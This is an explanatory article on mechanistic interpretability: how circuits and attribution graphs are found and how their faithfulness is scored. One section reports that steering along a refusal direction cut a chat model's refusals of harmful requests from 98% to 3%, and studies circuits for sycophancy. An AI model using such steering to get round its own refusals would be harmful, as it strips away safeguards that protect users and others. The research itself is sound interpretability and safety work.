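# Causal pathway diagrams of AI decisions: what they reveal and how faithful they are to the model's computation

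## What is a causal pathway diagram, and what would make one faithful?

A causal pathway diagram is a graph of how a neural network got from an input to an output. Its nodes stand for parts of the network's computation, and each arrow stands for a claim that one part influenced another. Most such diagrams come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, and most concern language models. For example, in a 2025 account of work at five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues traced how Gemma-2 2B, a small language model from Google, completes "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Their diagram has a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and other paths straight from Dallas to Austin.

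A reader would conclude that the model first identified the state and then its capital, with some help from a direct association between the two cities. That conclusion holds only if the arrows match what the network computed. Researchers call the degree of this match faithfulness.

### From tokens to a next-token score

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. Most language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that transformers are easier to analyze because they are modular and their parts add their results together.

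The computation starts with one vector, a list of numbers, for each token. This is the first state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer adds to it twice. The attention heads go first and move information between positions. A head assigns a weight to each position in the text so far, takes a weighted sum of what it reads there, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) follows, and it handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, puts the resulting numbers through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. The numbers in the middle are the MLP's neurons. Apart from a rescaling step, a layer computes:

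middle = old + Attention(old)

new = middle + MLP(middle)

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream at the final position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Another function then converts the logits into probabilities, and the gap between two logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) measured such a gap in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. It used prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right name scored 3.56 logits above the wrong one on average, and a gap of that size makes one token about 35 times as probable as the other.

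Each layer adds its output to the stream, so the final stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything that the heads and MLPs wrote into it. A researcher can therefore split a logit into one contribution per part. This split shows what each part wrote, but not why. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) similarly calls its own exact decomposition "an accounting identity" that does not test faithfulness.

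### What the nodes and arrows stand for

Diagrams differ mainly in what their nodes represent. The nodes closest to the architecture are model components, such as attention heads or whole MLP layers. Wang and colleagues' diagram for the Mary-and-John sentences has 26 attention heads in seven classes. But components rarely have a single function. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single heads and single neurons respond to several unrelated things, and that some representations may spread over several layers. Some researchers still use neurons as nodes because neurons are part of the model itself and can be found without further training.

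Other diagrams use features, which are learned directions in the model's activations. A feature is active on few inputs and often matches a recognisable concept, such as Texas. The nodes of an attribution graph are mostly features taken from a stand-in trained to imitate the model's MLP layers. Features are easier to interpret than attention heads, but the reader also has to trust that the stand-in matches the layers it replaces.

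A last type of diagram maps the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. Each node is a sentence, and each arrow represents the claim that one sentence influenced a later sentence or the answer. Because the nodes are the model's output, the diagram omits the internal computation that produced each sentence.

Diagrams also differ in scope. Wang and colleagues wanted one circuit for a whole task, whereas an attribution graph covers a single prompt. Lindsey and colleagues compare an attribution graph to an execution trace. It can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it computes *x* + *y*.

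Whatever the nodes are, it is safest to read an arrow as a claim about only the two nodes it connects. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. So even when two consecutive arrows are correct, changing the first node may not change the last.

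These diagrams have a short history. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues set out the "Circuits" programme, at first for image networks, and described a network as interpretable features joined by understandable algorithms. İrsoy and Alpaydın (2022), in *PathFinder*, drew "decision paths" through image classifiers as Sankey diagrams, the band charts engineers use to show energy flows. Wang and colleagues published their language-model circuit the same year. Attribution graphs followed in 2025, when Anthropic used them on its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, and other groups soon rebuilt the method for open models.

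### Why an arrow needs an intervention

PathFinder builds a diagram without interventions. İrsoy and Alpaydın ran images of handwritten digits through a trained network and sorted the activations at each layer into clusters. They connected clusters in successive layers with bands, where the width of each band is the number of images that fell into both clusters. Four paths covered 97.3% of the zeros, each corresponding to a different style of writing a zero. The diagram summarizes well which patterns of activity occur together, but it does not show how changing one pattern would affect the next, because the next layer may ignore the property that distinguishes a cluster.

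A researcher can find that out by changing a value inside the network and rerunning the rest of the computation. Mueller points out that neural networks suit this kind of experiment unusually well because the experimenter can read and set every value. Most of these experiments use one or more of three operations.

Ablation removes a part's contribution. The crudest version sets it to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts may depend on a signal that is always there. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zeroing and used averages instead. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, shows how misleading zeroing can be. He picked 12 neurons in the small model Qwen3-0.6B that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Zeroing them cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect.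 But when he gave the chosen neurons the values they take on *other* capital questions, the margin did not change, because their activations were nearly the same on every question. The model depended on these neurons, but he found no evidence that they carried information specific to Paris, so labelling their arrow "Paris" in a diagram would have been a mistake.

Activation patching is more selective. It copies a part's value from a run on one input into a run on another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Copying values from a run on "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but not the language or the type of question, so a shift from "Rome" towards "Paris" points to the parts that handle the landmark. However, patching cannot reveal a part that behaves identically on both prompts. For evidence of a single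 arrow, researchers use path patching, a narrower form in which the copied value reaches only one chosen later part. With it they can tell whether A affects the output through B, or affects it directly while B amplifies the signal.

Steering sets a feature to a chosen value, often a negative or an enlarged one. Lindsey and colleagues describe features in Llama-3.2 1B that track where a clause ends. In the fragment "Because the suspect changed the file", "the file" may be what the suspect changed or the subject of the next clause, as in "the file was discarded". Steering these features changed how the model continued the fragment. But setting a feature far outside its normal range shows what it can do to the output, which may not be what it did on the original prompt.

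### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to humans, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's prediction. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of the forecast. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasoning the model never used. Jacovi and Goldberg think this may be the worst case.

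Human approval therefore cannot test faithfulness. People who could tell by looking whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model. Nor do better decisions by users show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights, catch more errors and do better at their task, even though the highlights reflected nothing about how the model decided. The same worry applies to the path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. It is plausible because a person would reason that way, but a model that had memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin would give the same answer.

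Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against classifying explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. Any explanation simplifies, so someone can always find an input on which it fails, and it is more useful to ask how faithful it is for a given model, task or set of inputs. Researchers can't measure that degree directly. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they still rely on proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions from one task or model to another.

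### Four things to ask of a diagram

For diagrams of a model's internals, the usual proxies are interventions on the parts that the diagram includes or omits.

A set of parts is sufficient if it can produce the behaviour without the others. To test this, a researcher leaves the set alone and replaces the values of all the other parts, for instance with values from a different prompt. Wang and colleagues call this property "faithfulness". Their sense of the word is narrower than the one used here, because a set of parts can reproduce the output and still be a poor account of how the full model produced it.

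A set is necessary if the behaviour breaks when the researcher replaces the set itself. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other. They describe a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words. Replacing either the head's output or the neuron's breaks the completion, so both are necessary. In a run on random words, restoring the neuron's normal value brings "Prize" back, because that value already reflects the head's output, but restoring the head's output alone does not.

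A diagram is complete if it leaves out nothing the model uses. Wang and colleagues define this more precisely: the circuit and the full model should behave alike after any set of the circuit's nodes is removed from both. A diagram of 26 nodes has about 67 million such sets, which are hard to check in full, so they tested a sample. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, also call their test completeness, but it takes less computation. They remove the whole circuit and measure how badly the model does, which is the test of necessity described above.

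Minimality is the opposite requirement, that the diagram contain nothing unnecessary. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, each node must matter once some set of other nodes is removed, but it need not matter while all the others are working.

### Two equal signals

A case with redundancy shows why that last definition is indirect. Suppose two parts of a model, A and B, each carry a signal of strength 5, and the output is the larger of the two signals.

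| Experiment | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Delete A | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Delete B | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Delete both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a researcher deletes one part at a time and draws an arrow only when the output changes, the diagram will have no arrow for either part, even though both carry the answer and the output collapses when both are deleted. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In the standard example, which Mueller retells, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it.

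The same four runs give a different result if the researcher starts from the bottom row, where both signals are gone. Putting back either A or B alone restores the full output. Each part is therefore sufficient, but neither is necessary while the other is present. If the output were instead the smaller of the two signals, deleting either part would reveal it, but restoring one alone would have no effect. If the model added the signals, both procedures would find both parts. Chen and colleagues prove this in general for what they call OR, AND and ADDER gates. They also note that most methods for finding circuits start from the intact run and replace parts of it, so those methods tend to miss redundant routes.

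A diagram that shows only A passes the sufficiency test perfectly but fails on completeness, because when A is removed from both the diagram and the model, the diagram gives 0 and the model still gives 5. The diagram with both parts is complete. It is also minimal in Wang and colleagues' sense, since A decides the output once B is absent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through a yes-or-no version in which both parts copy the same input. A alone, B alone and the pair all reproduce the output without error, so preferring the smallest diagram rules out the complete one and leaves a tie between the two incomplete ones. Intervening on single parts does distinguish the diagrams. With the input off, switching B on changes the model's output but has no effect in the diagram that contains only A.

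The two equal signals are an extreme case of a common problem, and GPT-2 small comes close to it. When Wang and colleagues removed all the heads that copy the right name to the output, the logit gap fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) shows that this compensation can reverse a ranking of parts. Scored alone, the backups came out ahead of the primary heads, 0.74 to 0.14. When the researchers held later parts at their original values, so that those parts could not compensate, the primary heads led 1.16 to 0.60. Unlike the two equal signals, though, these backups mostly become active only when the primary heads fail, and such compensation tends to be partial. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated two fully redundant causes acting at once in a large language model, where effects more often add up.

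Deleting parts only in groups doesn't solve the problem. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) considers two components that a researcher can remove together without changing the output, even though removing either one alone changes it. This would happen if the components produced signals of +5 and −5 that cancel when the model adds them, and deleting both at once would make them look unused. A thorough test therefore has to delete parts both singly and in combination, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional part. Yavuz could test all 4,096 combinations of 12 neurons, but the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, have about 2 × 10⁴³.

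## How are circuits found by intervening on model components, and how is their faithfulness scored?

A circuit is a subgraph of a model's computation that researchers believe carries out a particular behaviour. Nobody can test every combination of parts in even a small model, so researchers search one part or one arrow at a time and then score the result as a whole. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the routine behind most of the early studies. Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that produce it and a metric, often the gap between two logits. They then decide what the nodes will be and run patching experiments to remove as many unneeded nodes and arrows as possible.

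The prompts come in pairs. The clean prompt produces the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt resembles it but lacks the information that determines the answer. Wang and colleagues, for example, corrupted "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" by putting in three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice and none was clearly right. Activation patching then goes as follows:

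1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the value of every part.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and record the metric.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, but overwrite one part with its stored value and let all later parts respond.
4. Take the change in the metric as that part's effect, and move on to the next part.

### Tracing a circuit by hand

Wang and colleagues called their task indirect object identification (IOI), because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". They worked backwards from the logits with path patching. For each attention head in GPT-2 small, they swapped in its value from a three-name prompt, but only along the routes that reach the logits without passing through another head. For three heads, this swap greatly reduced the gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John". These were heads 9.6 (layer 9, head 6, both counted from zero), 9.9 and 10.0. All three,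 which they called name movers, attend strongly to Mary and copy the name. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would write if it attended perfectly to some other name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 instead widened the gap. These heads, called negative name movers, lower the score of whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that they help the model hedge, which would reduce its training penalty for confident wrong guesses.

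Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers attend to Mary and not to John. An attention head computes how much to attend to each earlier position by comparing a vector at its own position, the query, with a vector at the earlier one, the key. It then copies a third vector, the value. Patching into the name movers' queries identified four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10). When these heads were patched, the name movers attended more to John, so Wang and colleagues called them S-inhibition heads, with S for the subject. They read mostly from the second "John" and pass on two signals, one for which name occurs twice and one for where it first appeared. The position signal has the larger effect.

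Patching into the values of the S-inhibition heads led to four earlier heads. Two attend from the second "John" to the first. The other two are induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. The induction heads depend on previous token heads, which mark each token with the one before it. Read from input to output, the diagram shows a simple procedure in which the model detects that "John" occurs twice, shifts attention away from "John", and copies the remaining name.

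Wang and colleagues found the backup heads while checking whether they had missed any copies of the name movers. Removing the name movers hardly changed the gap, so they repeated the path patching with those heads removed and picked the eight heads with the largest direct effect. When the name movers are intact, only four of the eight closely resemble them, and one mostly copies the first "John". Wang and colleagues suspect that the model learned to compensate because it was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

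The diagram omits MLPs because the researchers did not investigate what they compute. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them at once destroyed the behaviour. The circuit therefore describes how attention heads route names, but it relies on MLPs that it doesn't explain.

The circuit does imply, though, that if the model finds the answer by spotting a repeated name, repeating Mary should cause errors. Wang and colleagues put an extra sentence, "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift. GPT-2 small then gave John a higher probability than Mary 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit. The result is still useful evidence because it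 tests the diagram on a normal run, with no values overwritten inside the model.

### Automating the search with ACDC

All this took a lot of manual work. Conmy and colleagues automated the patching step with an algorithm called Automatic Circuit DisCovery, or ACDC. At the level of heads and MLPs, GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, since every part can read what any earlier part wrote to the residual stream. ACDC starts with all of them and visits the nodes from the output back to the input. At each node it tries the incoming edges one by one:

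1. Replace what passes along the edge with its value from the corrupted prompt, and leave all earlier deletions in place.
2. Measure how far the model's output probabilities are now from the original ones. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.
3. If the divergence grew by less than a chosen threshold, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise keep it.

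Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. These edges covered all five types of component in the earlier circuit.

The diagram ACDC produces depends on its settings. A higher threshold gives a smaller diagram, and in one case the order in which ACDC tested the edges changed the result. This can happen when two signals, A and B, are equal and the output is the larger of the two. ACDC deletes whichever it tests first, because the output stays the same, and then keeps the other, because deleting both would change the output. The diagram then shows only one of the two routes.

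ACDC also tends to miss parts that work against the answer. It did not recover the negative name movers when the metric was the logit gap, and with KL divergence it recovered them only at very small thresholds.

### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every edge, which becomes expensive in larger models. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Neel Nanda introduced in 2023, estimates the effects of all edges from two forward passes and one backward pass. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, give its formula for an edge from a source *u* to a target *v*:

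score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the source's activations on the clean and corrupted prompts. L is a loss, usually the metric with its sign reversed. ∇ᵥL is the gradient at the target, or how steeply the loss changes with the target's input on the clean prompt. The formula multiplies the change in activation by this slope, so it is exact only if the slope stays constant between the clean and corrupted values.

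Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses a gradient to estimate how much corrupting an edge would change the metric, and this estimate is often inaccurate. Suppose the metric equals an edge's activation up to a cap of 1, and the activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting the edge lowers the metric from 1 to 0, so the edge is essential. But EAP gives the edge a score of zero, because the metric is flat at an activation of 3 and the gradient there is zero.

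Hanna and colleagues fixed this with integrated gradients, a technique from earlier work on which input words matter to a model. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, measures the gradient at each blend and averages the results. With five steps, and an activation that moves in proportion to the blend, the gradients in the example are measured at activations of 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is −1 at the first, which is below the cap, and zero at the rest, so the average is −0.2. Multiplying by the change of −3 gives a score of 0.6. The estimate approaches the true effect of 1 as the number of steps grows. Blending also lets EAP-IG use KL divergence as the loss. Plain EAP can't, because on the clean prompt the model's output is identical to the reference, so the gradient is always zero.

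Hanna and colleagues saw the effects of this flaw when they compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. In the subject-verb agreement task, EAP's circuits were useless until they had 1,000 edges. EAP gave too little weight to the edge from the input to the first MLP, and many of the heads it chose had no input. Removing those heads from circuits of 100 and 200 edges left nothing. EAP-IG avoided this problem. But on the IOI task, with the logit gap as the metric, EAP and EAP-IG both levelled off at about 0.6 on a scale where 1 matches the full model, while circuits based on real patching quickly passed 0.8.

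Another error comes from adding up an edge's scores over all token positions. An edge that scores +100 at one position and −100 at another totals zero and is left out of the circuit, even though it can matter at both. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) measured this cancellation on the IOI task. Preventing it changed 17% of the edges in the top 1%, while switching to a different sample of prompts changed only about 4%. The paper's own method scores each position separately. On the task about years, its circuits matched the model about as well as circuits that ignored position and were orders of magnitude larger.

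### A score for what suffices and a score for what is needed

Once there is a candidate circuit C, two more runs test it as a whole. The circuit-only run keeps clean values on the circuit's edges and puts corrupted values everywhere else. The circuit-ablated run does the reverse. With *m* as the metric, the scores are:

F(C) = (m(circuit only) − m(corrupt)) / (m(clean) − m(corrupt))

N(C) = (m(clean) − m(circuit ablated)) / (m(clean) − m(corrupt))

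F is the share of the behaviour that the circuit produces alone, and N is the share that disappears without it. Suppose the logit gap is 3 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one, so there are 4 points to explain. The circuit alone gives 2.4, and the model without the circuit gives 1. Then

F = (2.4 + 1) / 4 = 0.85

N = (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5

The circuit alone produces 85% of the effect, but half the effect remains without it. Some other route, which the diagram omits, must therefore be able to produce part of the effect. The example of two equal signals is the extreme case, where a diagram with only A has F = 1 and N = 0.

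Many papers call F "faithfulness" and report it alone. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1–2% of the edges and an F of at least 85%. Other researchers have since adopted 85% as a pass mark, but it is a convention and has no special mathematical significance. The formula also varies. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance, dividing its logit gap of 3.10 by the full model's 3.56 without subtracting a corrupted value. By that formula, the circuit in the example scores 2.4 / 3, or 80%, which is below the 85% mark it meets when scored by F.

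Wang and colleagues found that a high faithfulness score can prove little. They built a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the negative name movers, and its logit gap was within 0.1 of the full model's, while their complete circuit's was off by 0.46. Only the completeness test distinguished the two circuits, and only in some versions. When the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, the complete circuit behaved like the model and the simpler one did not. Both circuits failed badly when the researchers searched for the sets whose removal did the most damage. The complete circuit's worst mismatch with the model was 3.09 logits, compared with an original gap of 3.56.

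### Refusal and sycophancy circuits

*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026) applies both scores and the 85% mark to behaviours that matter for safety in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with about 60 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. Earlier researchers had found directions in such models' activations that control refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Pushing the activations along the refusal direction, which is called steering, makes the model refuse more or less often. That doesn't show whether steering works through the model's usual computation, so the paper uses EAP-IG to find one set of edges that builds up the signal along a direction and another that carries the effect of steering from there to the output.

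| Circuit | Edges | F | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds the refusal signal | 699 | 98.8% | 93.9% |
| Carries refusal steering to the output | 8,000 | 87.1% | 99.7% |
| Builds the sycophancy signal in the prompt | 16,451 | 101.3% | 87.4% |
| Builds the sycophancy signal in the response | 14,656 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| Carries sycophancy steering to the output | 2,998 | 91.6% | 99.7% |

The circuit for the sycophancy signal in the response, the largest of its kind evaluated, fell short on faithfulness. For refusal, the faithfulness scores agreed with what the model wrote. The model normally refused 98% of 64 harmful requests, and steering cut that to 3%. When steering could act only through the circuit's 8,000 edges, the model refused 9%. Steering through a random graph of the same size had no effect.

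Some of their other results show that a circuit can score well without explaining much. The 3,000 top-ranked edges for the two sycophancy signals had F scores of 103% and 98%, higher than most of the circuits in the table. But these edges did not form complete paths from the input to the signal, and some fed directly into the signal. In a circuit-only run, such an edge carries its clean value, which already includes the effects of all the earlier parts. The researchers therefore also required a connected path, which increased the circuits to the sizes in the table.

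A circuit that scores well on the metric may also fail to reproduce the model's behavior over whole responses. One refusal circuit that ran from input to output scored 86.5%, just above the threshold. When only its edges kept their clean values, the model refused 75% of harmful requests, compared with 100% normally. This test used only 16 prompts.

For the steering circuits, the "clean" run in the formula is the steered one. The circuits' scores measure how well the edges carry an intervention, and Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu warn that the unsteered model may produce the same behaviour through other edges.

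### The same circuit under different tests

F depends on the experiment as well as the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that anyone running an ablation has to make:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Layers, attention heads and MLPs, neurons, features |
| What to replace | Nodes, single edges, whole paths |
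| Replacement value | Zero, an average, noise, a value from another prompt |
| Token positions | All of them, or only specific ones |
| Direction | Damage a clean run, or repair a corrupted one |
| Where to intervene | On the circuit, or on everything outside it |

Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known studies, found that no two had made the same choices, and then retested the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had specified the circuit as a set of edges but got their 87% score by ablating nodes, which leaves every connection between the circuit's heads in place, including those not in the diagram. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated edges at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score rose to well over 100%, meaning that the isolated circuit preferred "Mary" more strongly than the full model did. They found this worrying because this variant matches the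 published diagram best. The score fell when they used values from single corrupted prompts instead of averages, and when they ablated at every token position.

Scores also depended on whether the gaps were averaged before or after computing percentages, a choice papers rarely discuss. Suppose the full model's gaps on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the gaps first gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100%. Computing each prompt's percentage first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the gaps first. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they computed the percentages first.

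The example also shows how an average can hide errors that cancel. The IOI circuit's scores varied widely across individual prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Such outliers can arise when the full model barely prefers either name, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. But even the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. The circuit matches GPT-2 small on average but not on many individual sentences, which is a problem for a diagram meant to explain how the model completes each one.

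Miller and colleagues do not conclude that one method is right. Some of the choices amount to different questions about the circuit. Setting the other parts to zero removes all the information they supply, so the circuit has to include the parts that determine that a name comes next. Replacing their outputs with averages over similar sentences keeps that information, so the circuit only has to determine which name. A score of 87% therefore means little unless the paper states what the researchers replaced, where and with what. The order of averaging is harder to justify as a choice between different questions.

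### Overlap with a known circuit

Another way to judge an automatic method is to count how many parts its circuit shares with one people found by hand. EAP scores well on this measure. Hanna and colleagues tested whether overlap predicts faithfulness. They took circuits for nine tasks, each with an F of at least 85% on its own task, and ran them on the other tasks.

Across all pairs, the overlap between two circuits and their performance on each other's tasks had a correlation of 0.86, mostly because circuits with almost nothing in common fail on each other's tasks and nearly identical ones succeed. Overlap is a less reliable guide for the pairs in between. For example, one circuit completes "Tirana, the capital of" with the country, and another completes "diamonds, and other" with the category. Of all the nodes that appear in either circuit, 58% appear in both. The category circuit scored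 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on categories. Overlap is the same in both directions, so no formula based on it alone could predict both scores. The scores differ partly because the category circuit is much larger. It also matters which parts overlap, since a circuit that lacks the edge from the input to the first MLP often fails whatever else it contains.

### Better than chance, but short of the ideal

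A score of 87% has no obvious meaning until there is something to compare it with. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) supplies the comparison in the form of statistical tests. Three of them set an ideal standard:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better than the other.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should have no statistical relation to the performance of the full model.
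- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should change its output more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers added to it.

The researchers applied the three tests to six published circuits. Two came from tiny transformers that a compiler called Tracr had built from written programs, so their circuits were known in advance, and both passed all three tests. Of the two circuits from toy models, the one for repeating earlier sequences passed independence and minimality, and the one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The two circuits from GPT-2 small, for IOI and for the years task, failed all three tests. About 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and about half of those in the years circuit could be removed without loss.

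In an easier test, both circuits still matched the model significantly better than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's edges.

The same study found a problem with tests of necessity. For these two circuits, replacing the circuit's values with corrupted ones did more damage than replacing the values of the whole model. Replacing everything makes the model behave as it would on the corrupted prompt, but replacing only the circuit leaves a mixture of values from two prompts, which can change the output more. In the notation above, N can exceed 1, so a high N does not by itself show that a circuit is good. This problem did not occur when the researchers set the values to zero instead.

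Surplus edges may also come from another task the model was performing. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Skill Path* that if some prompts for a pattern-repeating task also involve arithmetic, the circuit can include paths for arithmetic. Those paths help reproduce the model's output, so a test of F gives no reason to remove them.

### Models with known circuits

Circuits found by hand are an unreliable standard for judging automatic methods. The IOI circuit has 1,041 edges in Conmy and colleagues' full version, and they expect that it includes some edges it shouldn't and lacks others that matter more. The circuit is also so well known that GPT-5 described its main classes of heads from memory, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), though it credited the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research. An AI agent could therefore appear to find this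 circuit without examining GPT-2.

Compiled models avoid both problems, but researchers can still disagree about which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues looked at a Tracr model that reports what fraction of the characters so far are *x*. One edge, from the input to an attention head, supplies only the position of each character. Positions are the same for every prompt, so swapping in a value from another prompt changes nothing and the edge seems irrelevant. Setting the value to zero, however, breaks the model. Conmy and colleagues had counted such edges as part of the true circuit but searched with values from other prompts, so their algorithms appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the true circuit and to search for it, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly.

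Tracr models don't resemble models that learned from data. *InterpBench* (2024) offers a compromise with 86 small transformers trained to implement known circuits. On these models, ACDC identified the true edges substantially better than subnetwork probing, an older method that learns which parts it can switch off. The difference between ACDC and EAP-IG was not statistically significant, which favours EAP-IG because it needs less compute. The paper presents the collection as a minimum requirement, because a method that fails on a tiny model with a single circuit is unlikely to work on a large one. Success is weaker evidence, since a language model runs many circuits at once.

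Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) from one such trained model and four ordinary language models of up to 8 billion parameters. The benchmark separates two goals that researchers had been calling faithfulness: finding circuits that perform well and finding circuits that match the model. It computes F for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and plots F against circuit size. The area under the curve measures performance, and higher is better. The area between the curve and the line F = 1 measures distance from the model, and zero is best. Circuits with an F of 2 at every size would score 2 on performance, twice the full model's level, but their distance of 1 would be worse than that of random circuits. Only the distance measures agreement with the model, and it also rewards finding parts that work against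 the answer.

In a competition that used this benchmark, three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). One team averaged the scores of several existing methods. This gave the best performance on IOI in GPT-2 small, 2.43, meaning that the circuits favoured the right name far more than the model does. Another team recalculated the edge scores on many resamples of the data and removed edges whose scores kept changing sign. Its circuits were among the closest to the model, at a distance of 0.02, compared with 0.03 for plain EAP and 0.75 for random circuits.

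There was little room for improvement on that task, but the gaps are larger on harder material. For difficult school science questions in Llama-3.1 8B, plain EAP had the best distance, 0.18, and the two versions of EAP-IG did worse, at 0.22 and 0.37.

On the model with a known circuit, Arad and colleagues measured how often each method ranked a true edge above a false one, where guessing would score about 50%. A version of EAP-IG that blends activations instead of inputs did best, at 81%. A version of EAP that uses average values scored 78%, and the original EAP-IG scored 71%. On GPT-2 small, however, the circuits from this version of EAP were about ten times as far from the model's behaviour as those from EAP-IG (0.29 against 0.03). EAP-IG therefore reproduced the model's output better but was worse at identifying true edges. This comparison is rough, because the two results come from different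 models and the GPT-2 test replaced values in a way that didn't match how this version of EAP had searched.

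## How is an attribution graph built?

An attribution graph is built from a single prompt, and most of its nodes are features, whereas finding a circuit of attention heads and MLP layers takes many pairs of prompts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that most later attribution graphs follow. One of its examples is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which an 18-layer research model at Anthropic completes with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model presumably works out the acronym instead of recalling it. "DAG" is a single token, and the graph has to show how the words in the prompt led to it.

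### Training the features

Single neurons can respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. A transcoder is a second network meant to separate these concepts. It takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output, using far more units, called features, than the MLP has neurons but keeping only a few active at once. An older tool, the sparse autoencoder, reconstructs a layer's activations from those same activations, so its features describe what the model represents at one point but not how an MLP turns its input into its output.

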